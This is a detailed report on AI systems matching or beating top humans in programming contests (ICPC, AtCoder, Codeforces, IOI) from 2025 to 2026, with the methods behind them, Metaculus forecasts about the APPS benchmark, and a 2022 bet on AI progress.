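Four teams each submitted one program for Problem C, and all four programs failed. Gemini solved the problem within half an hour. The task is to send liquid through a network of ducts so that a set of reservoirs fills as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. The reservoir that fills most slowly determines the total time, so the program has to make the smallest inflow as large as possible.

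A simple version has one source, two ducts and two reservoirs of equal size. The source supplies one liter a minute. All the liquid in the first duct reaches reservoir 1, but the second duct leaks half of its liquid on the way to reservoir 2. If the first duct gets a third of the liquid, reservoir 1 receives 1/3 liter a minute, and reservoir 2 receives half of the remaining 2/3, which is also 1/3. Any other division gives one reservoir less than 1/3.

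In a large network, nobody can find this balance by inspection. According to Lin and Cheng, Gemini's method gives each reservoir a "priority value", which measures how much a liter delivered there is worth. Once the priorities are fixed, the best setting is easy to find with dynamic programming. The program works backward from the reservoirs and calculates the value of a liter at each junction, which depends on the most valuable duct leading out of it. It then sends all the liquid at each junction through that duct.

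In the toy version, let reservoir 1 have priority p and reservoir 2 have priority 1 − p. A liter in the first duct is worth p, and a liter in the leaky duct is worth (1 − p)/2. With p = 0.5, the values are 0.5 and 0.25, so the program sends everything to reservoir 1. That setting is useless as an answer, because reservoir 2 stays empty, but the value of 0.5 is an upper limit on what any setting can achieve for both reservoirs. The minimax theorem guarantees that the lowest such limit is the answer itself. If $f_i(x)$ is the inflow of reservoir $i$ under setting $x$, and the priorities $p_i$ are not negative and add up to 1, then

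$$\max_x \min_i f_i(x) = \min_p \max_x \sum_i p_i f_i(x)$$

The left side is the original problem, which has infinitely many settings to balance. On the right side, the program only has to find the worst possible priorities. In the toy version, p = 0.2 gives a limit of 0.4, p = 0.5 gives 0.5, and p = 1/3 gives 1/3, which is the lowest limit and the correct answer.

The limits form a bowl-shaped curve, so the program can find the bottom by ternary search. It compares the limits at two points that divide the range into thirds and discards the outer third next to the higher limit. After 50 rounds, the remaining range is about two billionths of the original. Two reservoirs require one such search. Three require choosing two priorities, so the program runs one search inside another.

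None of these steps is unusual for a strong team. Commenters in *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user pykello, recognized the problem as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that existing software can solve quickly. But the teams had no such software at the contest, only the code in the 25 pages of notes that each could bring. One commenter estimated that a solver short enough for those notes would need trillions of operations. Another suspected that many teams had mistaken the task for an ordinary maximum-flow problem, which has well-known solutions.

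Teams also made few attempts at C. A team of three with one computer has to choose which problems to try, and a problem no one else has solved looks like a bad use of its time. An AI system can work on all 12 at once. The result therefore shows that Gemini could solve C quickly, but it doesn't show that the best teams were incapable of solving it.

### How equal the conditions were

Gemini competed remotely under the organizers' guidance, while OpenAI entered an onsite AI track. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that it received the problems in the same PDF as the teams and had the same five hours, and that the judge treated its programs "identically and concurrently" with theirs.

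*OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) claims that the AI systems had the same hardware as the students. That may be true of the machines that ran the submitted programs, but it cannot be true of the contest as a whole, because OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", according to a statement quoted by a commenter in the Codeforces thread. OpenAI was one of the two main sponsors of the finals.

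Both systems could run code before submitting it, as the students could. Google DeepMind used several agents that each proposed a solution, tested it in a terminal and improved it using all the attempts so far. OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky confirmed to Willison that OpenAI's models could compile and test programs but had no internet access. Unlike the students, both systems could use many copies of these tools at once.

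The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and correct, but Lin and Cheng acknowledge that it did not review the system, the process or the model that produced them. They also mention internal studies in which a similar version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2023 and 2024 finals. Those studies used past contests and had no outside judge.

Computing power is the largest remaining difference. Neither company disclosed how many programs its system generated or what they cost. The Hacker News user amluto compared the advantage to giving a human team a week instead of five hours, and added that a model can memorize far more code than fits in 25 pages of notes. The comparison is a guess, and a better estimate would require figures from the companies.

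Contestants also wondered when they could use such a system. One wrote that a public version of GPT-5 had run for more than 40 minutes on the first problem of a recent Div. 1 round without solving it. Google offered its subscribers only a lightweight version of Deep Think, and OpenAI had not released the experimental model that chose its submissions.

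## December 2025–December 2026: AI systems above the best human contestants

The AI systems at the 2025 finals ran on undisclosed amounts of hardware, and some of their models were not available to the public. In December 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI won an AtCoder contest with two commercially available models, at a cost of about $1,300. By September 2026, developers had reported that their systems beat every human in live Codeforces rounds, in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals and on IOI tasks. AtCoder ran its contests itself, but the Codeforces and IOI claims depend much more on the developers' own accounts.

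### ALE-Agent

AtCoder's regular heuristic contests last between four hours and two weeks and draw about a thousand programmers each. Sakana AI had worked with AtCoder on ALE-Bench, a benchmark based on these contests, and had special permission to enter its system, ALE-Agent, in live contests. On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent finished ahead of 804 human participants in AHC058, a four-hour contest.

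The contestants had to write a program that plans apple production over 500 steps by deciding which machines to upgrade and in what order. Some machines make apples, others build those machines, and so on up the hierarchy.

A simplified version shows why this is hard. Suppose ten turns remain, and a contestant can buy either an apple machine, which makes one apple a turn, or a builder, which adds one apple machine at the end of each turn. The apple machine makes 10 apples. The builder makes none itself, but its machines make 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45. A greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step, will never buy the builder if it counts only the apples a purchase makes directly. ALE-Agent's program avoided this by valuing machines that were not yet operating as if they already were, a rule Sakana AI calls "virtual power".

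The program then improved its plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, plus some that don't, to avoid getting stuck. Small changes, such as swapping two steps, rarely lead from one overall investment strategy to another. ALE-Agent therefore added three kinds of change that rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, and these contributed a lot to its final score.

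To write this program, ALE-Agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times, or about 20 calls a minute in total. It had the models write many programs in parallel, selected the best, summarized what had worked, and used the summary to guide the next batch. Model fees came to about $1,000. Sakana AI has not yet established which parts of this design mattered most.

ALE-Agent took first place with its first submission, two hours into the contest. It briefly fell behind yosupo, the eventual runner-up, but regained the lead about two and a half hours in and kept it.

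Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected it to be hard for language models because a good greedy method requires insight gained from experiments. He did not find that insight in ALE-Agent's logs, and he thought humans had still done better on the greedy part. The agent made up for this by trying far more variations than a person could. Sakana AI's claim that the win proves AI can make original scientific discoveries goes further than the evidence. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata said the solution went beyond what Nochide had expected, but noted that yosupo had also used large changes to the plan.

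The win was also ALE-Agent's first. Its rating across all its contests was 2592, which would have put it 66th among active users. The four-hour format may have helped, given AtCoder's warning about short contests.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the top of the Codeforces scale

Google reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, over 700 points above OpenAI's figure for o3 a year earlier. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places this rating eighth among human contestants, which fits the 2026 list in which tourist was eighth with 3428. Benq, who led that list with 3792, would finish ahead of a contestant rated 3455 about 87 percent of the time, according to the Elo formula.

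Google based Deep Think's rating on past problems rather than live rounds. Such ratings are unstable, so its exact rank means little, but Deep Think would still be among the strongest contestants on the site even if its rating were off by a few hundred points.

### How GrandCode works

Li and colleagues, a team called DeepReinforce, claimed in April 2026 that their system, GrandCode, had won three live Codeforces rounds. Its main solver is a version of Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters. A small classifier first sorts problems into five levels of difficulty. For easy problems, the solver writes many programs in parallel and the system tests them. For harder ones, the solver works with several other components.

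One of these, a smaller model, proposes a hypothesis about the problem. It might guess, for example, that the answer is the greatest distance between the first and last appearance of the same number in a list. In the list 3, 1, 3, 2, 1, that distance is 3, between the two 1s. The system checks the guess against a slow but reliable program on many small inputs. If they disagree, the system returns the counterexample to the model, which revises its guess. Only a hypothesis that passes every check goes to the main solver. Many contestants work the same way on problems such as *Colouring Game*. The system can also look up a sequence of small answers in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

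Another small model summarizes long chains of thought, which can exceed 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) on hard problems. A third writes tests meant to make candidate programs fail. Tests are most useful when two candidates give different outputs, since at least one is usually wrong. In a trial on 50 Codeforces problems, programs that passed the system's basic tests also passed the official ones on 42 problems. Better tests raised this to 48, and feedback from failed submissions raised it to 50.

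### Agentic GRPO

Training such a system is slow because each attempt goes through several rounds of writing, testing and debugging, and a single evaluation can take more than a minute. Ordinary GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, updates the model from an attempt only after the final reward. By then, updates from other attempts have changed the model, so the new update is based on the behavior of an outdated version.

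Li and colleagues' Agentic GRPO updates the model twice for each stage $t$ of an attempt. The first update comes as soon as that stage has its own reward, $r_t$. The method scales this reward by the same formula as ordinary GRPO. Once the final reward $r_N$ arrives, the method makes a second update in the same way from the difference

$$\delta_t = r_N - r_t$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem. Two pass the tests after the first stage, but only one of those is correct at the end.

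| Attempt | Stage reward | Final reward | First update | Correction | Sum | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

The model initially becomes more likely to repeat B's first stage, but the later correction more than cancels this increase. The sums differ slightly from the ordinary GRPO values because the method scales each update separately. Li and colleagues consider the separate scaling an advantage because it keeps either update from dominating the other.

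GrandCode also continues training during a contest. For a hard problem, it adjusts a small set of added parameters using only its attempts at that problem. One correct program is enough, so the system gradually gives more weight to its best attempts. With $N$ attempts ranked by reward, the attempt in place $j$ has the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\lambda j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{-\lambda m}}$$

When λ is 0, all attempts count equally. When λ is 1 and there are four attempts, their weights are 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent.

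Li and colleagues measured each stage on 100 problems, 20 at each level of difficulty.

| System | Problems solved (of 100) | Hardest level solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, before further training | 64 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75 | 7 |
| GrandCode before reinforcement learning | 72 | 7 |
| GrandCode after reinforcement learning | 81 | 13 |
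| GrandCode with training during the test | 85 | 15 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the number of the hardest problems solved, though the table does not show how much of this came from Agentic GRPO. The paper reports that the final system scored 73.5 out of 100 with problems weighted by level, from 1 to 5. But a system that solved 85 problems, including 15 of the hardest, would score at least 78, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

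### Three Codeforces rounds in March 2026

GrandCode entered three rounds in nine days, and Li and colleagues give two scores for each round. The joint score comes from a single account, which the team used to submit solutions to every problem. The separate score is the sum of the points each solution earned when the team submitted it as soon as it was ready.

| Round | Division | Joint score | Separate score | Last problem solved after |
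|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 (21 March) | Div. 2 | 8,334 | 9,269 | 51 minutes |
| 1088 (28 March) | Div. 1 and 2 | 15,008 | 16,511 | 101 minutes |
| 1089 (29 March) | Div. 2 | 9,506 | 11,596 | 57 minutes |

According to Li and colleagues, the joint account placed first in all three rounds and was the first to finish every problem. They conclude that AI now surpasses the strongest human programmers. But two of the rounds were Div. 2, and only Round 1088 was also meant for the strongest contestants, so their conclusion depends mostly on that round.

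GrandCode competed under the account names averyjones1, yokeko and Vortex1. Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI. Li and colleagues mention these removals and the closer scrutiny of high-ranking accounts, and say that the joint account submitted only when human contestants had nearly finished. This suggests that they were trying to avoid detection. DeepMind had permission from Codeforces to test AlphaCode, and Sakana AI had permission from AtCoder.

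Using unannounced accounts also weakens the evidence. Screenshots of the standings show that the accounts earned these scores, but not whether anyone helped the system. Only the joint score came from a single account, so the separate submissions must have come from other accounts. If those accounts submitted first, the team already knew which programs the judge would accept before using the joint account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may leave out some penalties for repeated attempts, but consider the effect small because no problem took more than four attempts. In an extreme case, with three failed attempts on each of Round 1087's six problems, the default rules would deduct 900 points, more than a tenth of the joint score.

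The human contestants in these rounds did not know they were competing against an AI system, and each of its accounts moved everyone who ranked below that account down one place.

### The AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI openly entered both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. A year earlier, Psyho had beaten its system in the ten-hour Heuristic division. In 2026 that division lasted two days, and the organizers chose a problem they expected to suit humans. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho wrote afterward that OpenAI had "completely demolished" the human contestants. He guessed they would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

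People lost by a wide margin despite the extra time, which makes it less likely that AI systems do well in heuristic contests only when time is short.

The Algorithm division took place the next day. Twelve of the world's best contestants had seven hours for five problems. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in this division in 2025. AtCoder had set aside 600,000 yen for any human who finished first and beat the AI.

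Psyho said the problems in AtCoder's onsite Algorithm finals require a lot of thought but relatively little code. Typing fast and knowing many standard methods therefore help less than in many contests. He considered problems D and E unusually hard even for AtCoder.

OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly. After two hours it had made several failed attempts at D and E, but no human had solved more than one problem. The Decoder reports that the system solved D after about three hours and E later.

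| | OpenAI's system | Best human (tour1st) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 5 | 3 |
| Points | 8,300 | 4,300 |

No human solved C or E, so the runner-up's three problems must have been A, B and D, and the entire 4,000-point gap came from C and E. The AI and the human contestants again differed in which problems were hardest for them. C was much easier than D for the AI, but at least one human solved D and none solved C.

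The system spent hours on D and E, whereas in OpenAI's tests on earlier contests it had usually solved everything in under an hour. Psyho saw a change from older models, which either found a solution quickly or never did. This one kept working through failed attempts for hours and eventually succeeded. It is therefore unlikely that the system just recognized familiar problems, since it would then have solved them early on.

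The developer on the livestream was Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI. He said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release, and a small harness, the software that runs a model and manages its attempts. This harness let the system use more computing power on a problem. The system had no internet access. Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

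In 2024, o1-ioi needed an elaborate selection procedure, so the small harness is further evidence that the models themselves had improved. But a small harness can still use an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI also sponsored the event, and its system took part as an exhibition entry. People could dispute the fairness of the match on these grounds, but the system did solve the problems. At the award ceremony, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

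### Training Nvidia's IOI system

The Decoder expected OpenAI's next target to be the IOI in August. The system known to have beaten the top score there came from Nvidia. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how it was built. The developers started with two open Nvidia models. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion, with 55 billion active.

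The team collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions and from online sites. For each problem, it assembled the statement, tests and reference solutions, then checked that known correct programs passed and known wrong ones failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions for training Nano and about 478,000 for Ultra. In some of these, DeepSeek improved an earlier program, as the Nvidia models would have to do in a contest. The team then gave Nano a further stage of reinforcement learning, which would have taken too much compute for Ultra. The trained versions are called Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

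The table shows what each stage added on the IOI 2025 tasks, which the team had kept out of the training data. The gold threshold that year was 438.3 points.

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one program per task | 130 | 273 |
| After training on worked solutions | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | – |
| With GenCorrect, 50 submissions per task | 468 | 502 |

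Reinforcement learning added only 11 points. Many attempts are so long that a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps were good. DeepSeek's R1 had gained much more from reinforcement learning, but Nano-CC had already learned from the reasoning of a much stronger model.

GenCorrect added more points than training did for both models.

### The GenCorrect loop

GenCorrect spreads the 50 submissions that the IOI allows per task over five rounds of ten. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs. The system then picks a varied set of ten, so that the submissions don't all fail for the same reason. If $C$ is the set of programs already picked, the next one is

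$$c_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{c \notin C} \; \min_{z \in C} \left[1 - \text{sim}(c, z)\right]$$

The system compares each remaining program with the most similar one already picked, then picks the program that differs most from its closest match. Suppose it has picked A and B. Program X has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B, and Y has 0.5 to both. X differs from its closest match by only 0.1, while Y differs by 0.5, so the system picks Y. It then groups every other program with the pick it most resembles and submits the most promising program from each group.

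The judge returns a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model sees three earlier programs and its best result so far on each subtask. The system chooses these programs to keep what already works, make progress on unsolved subtasks, and offer a different approach. Under the IOI's scoring, the model can work on a hard subtask without losing points it already has.

Human contestants get the same feedback and use it in much the same way. On the IOI 2025 tasks, Ultra-CC's average score rose from 344 points after one round to 502 after five. Nano-CC started slightly higher, at 361, but reached only 468. Ultra-CC, the larger model, was apparently better at using feedback on its failed attempts.

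Ultra-CC solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals at first and 9.6 after two rounds, then stopped improving. The judge gives no partial scores on these problems for the system to learn from.

### The score of 535.4

Before the IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues made a special version of Ultra-CC. They replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GLM-5.2, another open model, as the source of worked solutions. With one program per task, this raised the score on the 2025 problems from 50.7 to 59.4 percent of the points.

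They then stored the model's parameters with about four bits each. This lost much of that gain, lowering the score to 52.8 percent, but it let each chip generate text 3.7 times as fast, so the system could write many more programs within the five hours. In the last round, it wrote up to 1,000 programs per task instead of 200, tested them on 100 generated inputs, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

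This comes to as many as 1,800 programs per task. Before the team compressed it, this version of the model used an average of about 84,000 tokens per program. At that rate, the six tasks would take roughly 900 million tokens. The team used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once.

| IOI 2026 | Points (of 600) |
|---|---|
| Ultra-CC, live run | 535.4 |
| Ultra-CC, average of five later runs with standard GenCorrect | 521.72 |
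| Best human contestant | 498.27 |
| Gold threshold | 361.12 |

The live run took place during the contest, before the tasks were public, so the model could not have memorized them. Ficek and colleagues report that the model had the same time, submission limit and platform as the contestants, and no internet access. But the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so the claim that the team followed all the rules depends on the team's own report.

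The later runs ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 points. At least one fell just short of the best human's score, although the average was 23 points above it. The live score is within this range, so it is not evidence that the special last round helped.

Ficek and colleagues say their comparison used equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. They knew of no earlier AI system that had outscored the top contestant on any IOI problem set. They plan to release the model and the software needed to run it, but not all the training problems, because they don't have the right to redistribute some of them. Others could then repeat the test with the same tasks, but the tasks and their solutions will be public by then.

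### Scores for current models

Even strong open models score lower when they write one program per task than when they work as part of a larger system. Ficek and colleagues ran all the models in this table themselves. The IOI column gives the percentage of points earned, and the other columns give the percentage of problems solved on the first try.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
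|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| Ultra-CC (trained on DeepSeek's solutions) | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| Nano-CC | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.7 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 37.2 | 42.0 | 45.6 |

GLM-5.2's score of 66 percent is 396 of 600 points, about 42 below the gold threshold. GLM-5.2 outscored even the version of Ultra-CC that had learned from its solutions, so Nvidia's success in 2026 depended on repeated attempts and feedback to compensate for a weaker model.

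The score of Nemotron-Cascade-2, a small Nvidia model from March 2026, depends heavily on the set-up. Its 37.2 percent corresponds to about 223 points, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points on the same tasks, presumably with many submissions. The paper calls the model's results in this and two other competitions "solid gold", but its IOI score was less than one point above the gold threshold.

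The strongest closed models have done better. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got full marks in Vals AI's IOI test, though it was not a live contest.

### Where humans still win

Humans lost to the strongest AI systems in the most recent reported match in every major format covered here, but they still beat some other systems. On the 2025 ICPC problems, Ultra-CC solved an average of 9.6 with repeated attempts, while the best university team solved 11. ALE-Agent won a contest, but its place outside the top 50 shows that it is still weaker overall than dozens of people.

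The AI lead is least certain in very long heuristic contests. AtCoder runs some that last up to two weeks, and Sakana AI still listed tasks lasting several days or more as a goal for its agents. If Psyho is right that humans needed a few more days to match OpenAI's two-day score, they could reach that score in a two-week contest. But the system could use the extra time too, and Understanding AI describes the July finals as probably the last realistic chance for humans to beat the top models.

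The next ICPC world finals for university teams, in Dubai, have been postponed from 15–20 November 2026 to 4–9 April 2027, according to the dates now listed on the ICPC website. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, which gave the original dates, named OpenAI and Google among the sponsors.

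## Forecasts about APPS, 2021–2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the Algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, The Decoder reported. Some of the earliest forecasts about AI in competitive programming were still unresolved that year because they depend on scores on APPS, a 2021 benchmark that laboratories had largely stopped using.

### How a Metaculus date question works

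On the forecasting site Metaculus, users answer a date question by spreading their probability over the dates when an event could happen. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent ones, and shows its lower quartile, median and upper quartile. These are the dates by which the community gives the event a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of happening.

One such question, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level...* (2021), covers APPS problems, with a single attempt at each. It opened on 18 June 2021, a month after the benchmark came out, and can stay open until 2081. On 4 July 2025, the community forecast had a lower quartile of 31 July 2025, a median of 8 April 2027 and an upper quartile of 7 November 2029. The community put half of its probability on a range of more than four years, so the median alone greatly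 overstates the forecast's precision. It gave a 0.4 percent chance that the event would not happen by 2081.

Under the resolution criteria, the event has happened when an AI reaches a strict accuracy above 80 percent on the competition-level problems in APPS, with one program per problem. Someone must run the AI on APPS and publish the score before Metaculus can resolve the question. Metaculus then resolves it to the date of that result and scores the forecasters by how much probability they put near that date.

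### Why the median moved later

| Date of the forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 18 March 2027 | 3 February 2030 | 138 |
| 4 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 8 April 2027 | 7 November 2029 | 139 |
| 19 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 5 April 2027 | 12 November 2029 | 140 |
| 15 October 2025 | 27 September 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 21 February 2030 | 141 |

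Between February and October 2025, the median on Metaculus moved 69 days later. Most of the change came after 19 July, when the median was still 5 April 2027. In the following three months, OpenAI's systems placed sixth at the IOI and solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals. The October figures come from a list of related questions beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024).

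A later median does not necessarily mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic. About eight months passed between the first and last rows, so the median went from about 25 months away to 19. Without any new information, it should have moved much further. In February the community gave a 25 percent chance to dates before 25 June 2025. When that day passed without a result, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have removed this part of the curve and scaled up the remaining 75 percent. The new median would then be the date by which the old curve reached

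$$25 + \frac{75}{2} = 62.5 \text{ percent}$$

That date is somewhere around the middle of 2028, over a year later than the actual median in October.

Good news about AI may have canceled most of this shift, but many forecasters had probably just not returned to the question. By 15 October, the lower quartile was 18 days in the past, so the community still had more than a quarter of its probability on dates that had passed. Some forecasters may have thought that a model had already passed 80 percent unnoticed, but outdated forecasts are a simpler explanation, especially since only three new people had joined since February.

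Another possible explanation is that nobody was reporting APPS scores any more. The highest competition-level score that can be traced to a paper is still 38.0 percent, from a system built on GPT-4o. Medals at the IOI and ICPC showed what AI systems could do but gave forecasters no reason to expect anyone to run those systems on APPS. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since running the 1,000 competition problems would cost $6,500 at the $6.50 per test that GPT-6 Astra cost in Vals AI's IOI evaluation, and most of them are probably cheaper to solve than an IOI task.

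The missing scores don't explain very well why the APPS median moved 69 days later, because the median for at least one question unrelated to APPS also moved later. In February 2025, the median for when an AI would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts was 11 August 2030, and by October it was January 2031. The missing scores better explain why the APPS median did not move much earlier after the medals, as it should have if forecasters had expected someone to test the winning systems on APPS.

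Faults in APPS also make it hard to know what score a very strong model would get. In the sample that Quan and colleagues checked, nearly a third of the competition problems had more than one correct output. If the same is true of the full set and the grader accepts only the stored output, even a model that solved every problem could score below 80 percent. The weak tests, however, raise scores by letting wrong programs pass. Finding out which effect is larger would require running a strong model and checking its failures by hand.

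Benchmarks often go out of use as quickly as APPS did. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker says that most benchmarks last only months before models reach the top scores, and very good ones perhaps a year or two. Laboratories stopped using the competition problems in APPS, however, while published scores were still low. A forecasting question that may stay open for 60 years needs a rule for what happens if people stop using its benchmark, whatever the reason.

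### The yearly question on introductory problems

Metaculus also asked what the best first-try score on the introductory problems in APPS would be at the end of each year from 2022 to 2025. These questions had fixed end dates, so forecasters predicted a percentage instead of a date.

| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% | 7.08% |
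| 2023 | 32.9% | 42.5% | 54.6% | 54.5% |
| 2024 | 67.9% | 73.4% | 79.8% | none by June 2026 |
| 2025 | 76.3% | 84.2% | 91.4% | none by June 2026 |

The median forecast was about 5 points too high in 2022 and 12 points too low in 2023. Both results fell between the quartiles, though the 2023 result was only a tenth of a point below the upper one. According to Metaculus, six people forecast the 2022 result and seven the 2023 result, so the medians hardly represent a crowd, and one person could have moved either noticeably.

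Metaculus gives the community a "baseline score" of −1.0 for 2023, compared with 55.1 for 2022. A forecaster who considers every value in the allowed range equally likely scores zero, so the community's 2023 forecasts, averaged over the time the question was open, did slightly worse than that.

Whether the forecasters were too optimistic about 2022 also depends on what counts as a first try. CodeRL's 7.08 percent came from one program per problem, but CodeChain's 54.5 percent for 2023 came after several batches of programs were filtered on the example tests. If Metaculus had accepted filtered scores for 2022 too, Codex's 22.78 percent from 2021 would have put the result above the upper quartile, and the forecasters would have been too cautious in both years.

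The 2023 result could have been higher as well. With CodeT's filter added, CodeChain reached 62.7 percent, well outside the forecasters' middle range.

Forecasting for 2024 and 2025 closed on 29 September 2025. Metaculus had planned to resolve the question by the end of that year but still listed it as awaiting resolution in June 2026. By then, 43 people had forecast on at least one of the four years, so the lack of a resolution was a bigger problem than the number of forecasters.

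The scores published since the deadline are inconclusive. GPT-4o alone, a model from 2024, scored 63.8 percent, which is below the lower quartile for that year. Teams of agents built on it scored 89.4 and 92.1 percent, near the upper quartile for 2025. All three scores probably come from fewer than 50 problems.

### The 2022 bet

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30 percent, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to treat this as an emergency. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim much too strong. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (people who expect artificial general intelligence soon), they listed seven possible achievements and offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of them would happen by a deadline.

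Later that year, Barnett went through the list again and concluded that he had set nearly all the bars too low.

| Achievement | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | Guessing already gives 25%, and scores were rising fast |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Likely if computing power kept doubling every six months |
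| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on competition-level APPS problems | Wrong programs can pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that handles dishes reliably and at nearly human speed | Still a sound prediction |
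| Teslas that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

For APPS, the terms required a public document showing average strict accuracy above 80 percent with one program per problem. They excluded results from models trained on any of the test problems. Because the APPS problems and many of their solutions had been online from the start, this rule would probably have disqualified most later models, or at least led to disputes about them. Commenters did later argue over whether MATH had leaked into training data.

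Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the version with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the version with a deadline of 1 January 2030. To expect a profit, Tomás B. had to think two or more achievements were more than 50 percent likely, and Helm-Burger had to think they were more than 75 percent likely.

Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet but considered it worth making because of the odds. If he had a 40 percent chance of winning $1,500 and a 60 percent chance of losing $500, for example, he would gain $300 on average. After a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH that summer, he lowered his estimated chances of winning to 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, the break-even point for each.

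Much of the argument in the comments was about whether the bet tested the original claim. Someone who thought disaster had a 30 percent chance had no obvious reason to accept a bet that required 50 or 75 percent confidence. Barnett replied that all seven achievements fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30 percent chance should consider achieving two of them much more likely. His argument works for the mathematics and programming conditions, but less well for the robot and the cars. The original poster had imagined an AI that was extremely good at software engineering but hardly better than existing systems at understanding the physical world. Of the seven achievements, he considered only MMLU and APPS likely in that scenario.

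Other commenters thought that even odds on such achievements by 2026 already implied short timelines. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. The bet could therefore show that he had underestimated progress on benchmarks without settling the more important disagreement about when AI would change the world.

Another problem was that people who expect a catastrophe have little use for money that arrives afterward. One solution is for the skeptic to pay first and get the money back, with a profit, if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan had made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Helm-Burger was not worried about the problem, since he was betting on frightening progress rather than the end of the world, and he mainly wanted to show that he took his own beliefs seriously. A commenter pointed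 out that winning would earn him 33 percent over nearly eight years, or about 4 percent a year, less than one might expect from an index fund.

The commenters also disagreed about APPS. One, who worked with robots, predicted that no model would reach 80 percent by 2030, although he expected more progress on APPS than on MATH because so much training data was available. Another expected all seven achievements by 2024.

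Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and before anyone had shown that two of the conditions were met. GPT-4 averaged above 80 percent on MMLU, but Barnett pointed out that the bet required this on every task. When a commenter suggested that a planned British supercomputer would meet the $1 billion condition, he replied that the money had to be spent on a single training run. He was still fairly sure he would lose, and he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

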